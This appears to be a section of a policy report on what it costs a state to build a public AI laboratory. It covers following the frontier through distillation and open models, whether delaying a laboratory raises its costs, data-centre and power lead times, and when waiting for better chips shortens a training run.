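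Switzerland's Apertus is the closest example of a publicly built model that follows the frontier. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, whose Alps computer has 10,752 Nvidia chips, according to *Apertus* (2025). *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, estimates that training the 70-billion-weight version took about 6 million chip-hours on 4,096 chips. The guide doesn't include a price, but at DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour the run would have cost about $12 million. The 100 million GPU-hours a year that seven European states are considering for their joint laboratory would be enough for about 16 such runs.

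Apertus took more than twice as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3, yet it is further from the frontier. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which describes the second version, reports that models with fully published data and code still trail open-weight ones. One likely reason is that the Swiss team trains only on openly available data, removes websites that have opted out and excludes material with restrictive licences. For the second version, further pre-training took about 2 million GPU-hours of the 9 million allocated to the whole project. The total allocation was therefore about 4.5 times the pre-training compute, a ratio close to MiniMax's, which suggests that a public laboratory behind the frontier also needs several times the compute of its main run.

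### How far followers depend on leaders

A laboratory behind the frontier can spend less partly because it can build on the leader's work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute keep up, and concludes that these laboratories probably cannot close the whole gap through efficiency.

Epoch AI thinks smaller laboratories have no advantage in inventing better methods, because testing ideas takes compute and the leaders pay researchers more. Some improvements also help more at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than its predecessor in runs of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, but 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. If this pattern is general, a follower with small runs gains less from each improvement than the leader does.

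Copying works better. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less compute. But MiniMax and Z.ai have still had to pay for experiments despite copying.

Training on a leading model's outputs probably saves the most. Epoch AI estimates that it cuts the compute needed for broad capability several-fold. It also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) were enough to transfer much of R1's ability to smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them.

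Distillation has limits. On a mathematics competition test, R1 scored 80%, a distilled model of about the same size scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 29%. A follower also still has to pay for reinforcement learning, which distillation does not replace. A state could hardly let a public laboratory break a company's terms of use, but the laboratory could still get some of the benefit with the leaders' permission or by using open-weight models as teachers.

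### The case against following

Robinson and colleagues argue that following the frontier at a distance is no substitute for a multinational frontier laboratory. But they concede that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier while spending less, and that the partnership they propose need not match American or Chinese spending in the short term, so in practice their proposal is fairly close to following.

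Their first concern is access. A foreign provider can cut off a closed model, and even open models can come with conditions, such as Llama's ban on most military uses. This is a good reason not to depend on imported models, but a much weaker objection to a public laboratory that trains its own models a few months late, because the state would control them. Epoch AI also classes the weights of some open models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, as unrestricted, and a state that has downloaded them can keep using them.

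Robinson and colleagues also expect security agencies to stop the release of open models once the models become dangerous. Capabilities that would worry the agencies already exist. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could turn published but not yet distributed security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Some companies, including Alibaba, are also becoming less open for commercial reasons, but Chinese developers were still releasing strong open models in 2026. If releases stopped and the leaders' methods stayed secret, the follower would have to use older methods, as in the first row of the table of shares. A laboratory four months behind would then need 58% of the leader's budget instead of 41%, and one a year behind would need 20% instead of 7%.

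The blueprint is right that the costs continue, since a follower has to spend more every year. But a leader's costs grow just as fast from a higher starting point, so this is an argument against leading as well as following. Robinson and colleagues add that an economy that relies on weaker models loses efficiency. That would happen only if the state kept its businesses from buying better foreign models. A public laboratory could instead serve as a fallback in case foreign suppliers withdrew.

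They also expect the leaders' advantage to widen, because high fixed costs favour a few large companies. On Epoch AI's general index, open models were about three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026, a change too small to show whether the lead is widening. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI systems may soon do much of the research, and the leaders could then use their best models to improve their methods faster than outsiders could copy them. Epoch AI expects such an effect within a few years, though it considers the present gains too small to change the competition. A state that chose to follow would need to watch for this, because it would fall further behind and have to spend a larger fraction of what the leader spends, even if its own plans stayed the same.

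## Does each year of delay make a public laboratory more expensive?

Delay makes a public laboratory much more expensive if the state wants to stay at the frontier for a set number of years. If the state only wants to reach the frontier by a set date, waiting a year saves a little money. If it wants to match today's leading model, waiting a year cuts the cost of the training run by more than three quarters.

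### The argument

Supporters of public laboratories often treat delay as costly in itself. Reddel and Pataki write that "catching up will only become more and more expensive the longer the EU waits". The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative expected the funding that its laboratory needs to rise 5 to 10 times a year. In *An Airbus for AI* (2025), the group Public AI warns that training costs are rising fast and that public alternatives may not arrive in time. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

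1. The cost of a frontier training run multiplies every year.
2. The laboratory has to reach the frontier.
3. Therefore, a laboratory that starts later needs a larger fund.

There is good evidence that the largest training runs are getting more expensive, with costs growing 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold a year. But this doesn't establish that each year of delay makes a public laboratory more expensive. That also depends on how long the laboratory has to stay at the frontier, and whether it has to match today's frontier or a later year's.

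### What the state wants to buy

The table applies the fund formula to a first run of $1 billion, costs that grow 2.4-fold a year and a 5% return. It covers only final training runs, so a whole laboratory would need about 12 times as much.

| Aim | Fund if the laboratory starts now | Fund on the start date, one year later | Sum to set aside today for the later start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five yearly runs at the frontier | $47.7B | $114.6B | $109.1B |
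| Frontier runs up to a date four years from now | $47.7B | $49.1B | $46.7B |
| Match today's leading model, if methods improve 3-fold a year | $1.0B | $0.22B | $0.21B |
| Match today's leading model, if methods improve 6-fold a year | $1.0B | $0.11B | $0.11B |

Waiting a year more than doubles the bill for a state that wants five years at the frontier. The state skips today's $1 billion run and adds a run five years from now that costs $80 billion, or $62 billion in today's money. The bill rises because the state has replaced a small run with a much larger one, though the delay doesn't raise the price of any given run. The larger run also gives the state a more capable model.

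If the end date is fixed, starting a year later saves $1 billion because the programme skips its first run and adds none at the end, although the laboratory's entry run then costs $2.4 billion. A state that cared only about the last year could wait four years and pay for a single $33 billion run, which would require setting aside $27 billion today.

Matching today's leading model gets cheaper because chips and training methods both improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its cost after two years. These figures imply that costs fell about 3.8-fold a year in the first case and 3.2-fold in the second, somewhat more slowly than the 4.5-fold rate used to calculate the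 $0.22 billion in the table. At the slower rates, the run would cost $0.27 billion to $0.32 billion after a year.

The delay argument is valid for the Initiative's aim of lasting leadership. The proposal for a European institute is closer to the second row, because it planned a single purchase of chips and aimed to compete by 2026. The argument is wrong for a government with the third aim, which wants reliable models for its hospitals and ministries.

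### What a newcomer loses by waiting

The $1 billion saving assumes that a laboratory with no experience can complete a $2.4 billion run at the first attempt. Meta's experience with OPT-175B, its 2022 counterpart to GPT-3, suggests otherwise. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) cites the team's logbook, which records so many failures on a cluster of 128 servers that the team could not train for more than a day or two without interruption.

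Experience with other large computations only partly prepares people to train language models. Argonne, an American national laboratory, teaches supercomputing specialists to do this on its Aurora and Polaris machines. Its slides, *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), are written for specialists who may never have trained a language model at scale. The slides call data preparation "the first wall" and focus on keeping a run going across the full machine. A public laboratory would probably recruit from similar computing centres.

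OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2, provides a rare measure of how much the lessons of one training run can reduce the training needed for the next. OpenAI upgraded the system step by step during training, then trained a new copy from scratch with the final code. The copy needed 20% of the training and won 98% of its games against the original. A comment on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* quotes OpenAI as saying that the second run would have been impossible without the lessons of the first.

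These cases show that practice matters, but it need not take place at the frontier. Suppose an inexperienced laboratory's entry run fails and has to be repeated in a year's time, at a cost of $2.4 billion, equivalent to $2.3 billion today. A practice run at today's frontier costs $1 billion, so it pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of a repeat by about 44 percentage points. Matching a year-old model costs $67 million, about a fifteenth as much, and pays for itself if it lowers that chance by only 3 points. The laboratory would learn less from the smaller run, since some faults appear only on a full-size cluster, but it is probably still the better bargain.

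A laboratory can also hire people who have already practised. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing similar about GPT-4. They think better methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. Reddel and Pataki cite a study finding that 55% of top AI talent is in the United States and Britain, and suggest recruiting a few famous scientists to attract others. The American and British AI safety institutes did this when they hired Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. Hiring doesn't require a frontier cluster, so a state could start years before it pays for a frontier run.

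A laboratory with customers would also lose a year of income by waiting. If a public laboratory with a $12 billion budget earned the same share of its spending as Z.ai or MiniMax, it would take in $1 billion to $2 billion in its first year, so waiting would still save about $10 billion. A laboratory that came as close as Anthropic to covering its costs would save very little by waiting. Customers lost during the delay may also be hard to win back. Pilz, Heim and Brown point to Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, making it harder for users to switch to another company's model.

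### Sites, power and chips

A laboratory that owns its computers cannot start until its data centre is built. On a budget of $12 billion a year, it needs a data centre of nearly one gigawatt, which Epoch AI estimates would take about 2.1 years to build. If a parliament approved the laboratory today and training costs grew 2.4-fold a year, an entry run that costs $1 billion now would cost $6.3 billion by the time the data centre was finished.

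The 2.1 years are an average across sites that took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). If construction took 3.6 years, the entry run would cost $23 billion. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show work on the land until the whole facility can draw one gigawatt. This leaves out the time a state would need to choose a site and raise the money, which could take longer than construction in a partnership of several states. All the sites are in the United States, and most belong to companies that had built large data centres before.

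Even those companies miss their plans. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass one gigawatt of total power by July 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three of them, in New Carlisle, Memphis and Abilene, with 824 to 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overheads typically add about 30%, so all three have probably passed one gigawatt. The other two, Microsoft's and Meta's, rank lower and may not have. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI withdrew from an expansion at Abilene after construction had begun, and that the town of Lordstown banned future data centres.

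Connecting a data center to power can take longer than constructing its buildings. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, report queues of more than five years for a grid connection in some American regions, and waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines. They compared grid power with three off-grid systems, one using gas turbines and two combining solar panels with batteries. Their cost for each unit of electricity includes the value of the computing lost while a site waits for power.

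Solar panels and batteries that feed the site with direct current are rarely the cheapest source on the energy bill alone, but an earlier study estimated that developers can get permits and build such systems in about two years. When Newkirk and colleagues also counted the lost computing, this design became the cheapest in 85% of the American locations they modelled. The share fell to 55% if gas plants arrived faster than they assumed. A public laboratory could also choose this design, since energy is a small part of its costs, but only if it has the staff and plans to use the computing as soon as the power arrives. The American results are also a poor guide to Northern Europe, which gets much less sun.

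Unlike power, chips are better ordered late. At the present rate of improvement, a cluster that sits idle for a year until its building is ready loses a third of its value, or about $8 billion for a one-gigawatt site.

Scientists met this problem long before the AI boom. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on the vibrations of stars, describes a parallel computer that researchers built for their calculations. Soon after they finished it, processors had become four times as fast, and a new machine with 16 processors would have matched theirs.

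A state can therefore apply for a grid connection, prepare a site and hire staff now, since these steps take the longest and cost the least, and wait to buy chips until the building is nearly ready. If it decides against a frontier laboratory before then, it will own a site with power, which it could probably sell or lease.

### Newcomers that started late

The best evidence on late entry comes from xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. Two years later xAI released Grok 4, whose training run is still the most expensive with a published estimate. The company made up for its late start by building quickly. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* reports that it built its first Colossus cluster from scratch in 122 days. By November 2026, its second site had the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the largest known.

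xAI spent heavily to catch up. It is now part of SpaceX, whose AI division lost $1.56 billion in 2024 and $6.36 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. These figures include the social network X, so they overstate the laboratory's own losses. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* puts the division's capital spending on data centres and chips at $12.7 billion in 2025. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, reports capital spending of $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than the $15 billion with which the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative hoped to start a laboratory.

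xAI's spending gave it computing capacity more reliably than leading models. Sriram writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have so far overshadowed xAI's software, including its Grok models. The division earned $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly by renting out computers to developers such as Anthropic and Google. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, also credits Grok and the purchase of Cursor, a coding tool. A late entrant with enough capital could thus reach frontier scale within two years and, if its models disappointed, recover part of its costs by renting computers to rivals. But this is only one case, and no public laboratory will have a founder who can spend billions without a vote, as xAI did.

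Meta is a less clear example, because it had large data centres and an established research group before it trained its first large language model. Still, it shows that a well-equipped organisation can practise cheaply. The OPT run that kept breaking down cost about $2 million. Two years later Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which would have cost about $170 million at cloud prices and was among the largest runs of its time.

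### When waiting finishes a computation sooner

Astronomers worked out in 1999 when it pays to postpone a computation. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take N months on today's computer then finishes, if the researcher waits s months and buys a newer machine, after

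s + N × 2<sup>−s/18</sup> months.

Waiting for a faster machine delays a short calculation but lets a long one finish sooner. The boundary is 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 months. A calculation that would take 41 months if begun now is best put off for a year. It then takes 26 months and finishes about three months sooner.

Sevilla and colleagues applied the idea to AI. They imagined a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline, who can start early and train for longer or start late on better chips. The developer gets the most from the budget if the run lasts

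best length in years = 1 ÷ g,

where g is the natural logarithm of the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year. With better chips alone, they found a best length of 3.6 years. With better methods as well, it fell to 1.2 years. Epoch AI later updated the calculation with a 3-fold yearly gain from methods and 1.35-fold from chips, and arrived at 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14. The newer chip figure of 1.49 gives 8 months, and a 6-fold gain from methods gives five and a half.

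A frontier run lasts roughly three to six months, so a laboratory that can already pay for one would gain little or no time by waiting. A laboratory with little computing time could finish sooner by waiting. Repeating Grok 4's run would take 29 months with the computing time that the seven states behind the European Future AI Initiative are considering, if each of their chips matched an H100. If methods improve 3-fold a year, the laboratory could wait 11 months, train for another 11 with the better method, and finish nearly eight months earlier. It could use the wait for experiments and smaller models, so it wouldn't need to postpone opening.

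Sevilla and colleagues think laboratories that rent chips have an even stronger reason to wait, because they can start shortly before the deadline and train briefly on a much larger number of newer chips. This works only if enough chips are available to rent at a stable price. A laboratory that had waited until early 2026 would have paid more per chip-hour.

These calculations assume that chips and methods will keep improving, which may not happen. *Simulations* (2012), an essay on the pitfalls of computer simulation, presents the same calculation as the astronomers' and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If chips and methods stopped improving, a laboratory would gain nothing by waiting.

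### How cheaper training affects leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why waiting can make it cheaper for a state to reach a given level of performance but more expensive to match the leading developers. They separate two effects of better chips and methods. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, so more organisations can afford it each year. The performance effect raises what every developer can achieve with a given sum, and the leaders use the same improvements to move the frontier forward.

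In Pilz, Heim and Brown's model, the leading AI developers keep their advantage even if nobody's budget grows. In practice, the leaders' budgets have grown fastest, and their private methods and custom chips widen the gap. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the lead to last unless performance reaches a point where extra accuracy has no practical use. Software that reads handwritten digits reached that point in the early 2000s.

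*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) is more optimistic about small budgets. It uses published scaling laws to estimate how well two models would predict text, one trained by a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year and the other by an individual who always spends $1,000. The leader pulls ahead at first, but the gap later shrinks as both models approach the best possible prediction. This is weak evidence that a state could wait for the gap to close by itself, because a small advantage in predicting text can still matter a great deal in use.

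How much a lag matters also depends on the task. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that in direct competition, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better model can take most of the gains. They also suggest that leading developers could use their models to find security flaws before attackers with weaker models do. A state that wants its laboratory for cyber defence would therefore lose more by waiting than one that wants help with paperwork.

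### If costs stop rising so fast

For a programme of fixed length, each year of delay multiplies the sum that the state must set aside today by the annual growth factor of training costs divided by one plus the annual rate of return.

| Growth factor per year | Fund for five runs, starting now | Sum to set aside today for a start in one year | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | $176B | $587B | 3.3 times as much |
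| 2.4 | $48B | $109B | 2.3 times as much |
| 1.5 | $11.6B | $16.5B | 1.4 times as much |
| 1 (constant cost) | $4.5B | $4.3B | 5% less |

Growth could slow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach their optimal length around May 2027 (range August 2025 to September 2029). Developers could use larger clusters to make up for the lost growth. Bengio and colleagues say companies may also cut their investment sharply if it doesn't bring in revenue. They expect the next generation of runs to cost $1 billion to $10 billion, so even near-term costs are uncertain.

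Waiting would still cost more if the growth in costs slowed. If costs grew 2.4-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold a year after that, five runs starting today would need $18 billion, and five starting next year would need $26 billion in today's money. Waiting saves money under this aim only if costs almost stop growing, or if a slump lets the state buy chips and hire researchers at a discount.

The uncertainty does affect how much a state should commit at once. In the same slowdown, a state that had put the full $48 billion into a fund on the first day would have locked away $30 billion that the laboratory did not end up needing. Sevilla and colleagues similarly argue that a developer unsure of the future should avoid tying up capital in long training runs. Yearly appropriations would let a parliament follow that advice without postponing the laboratory.
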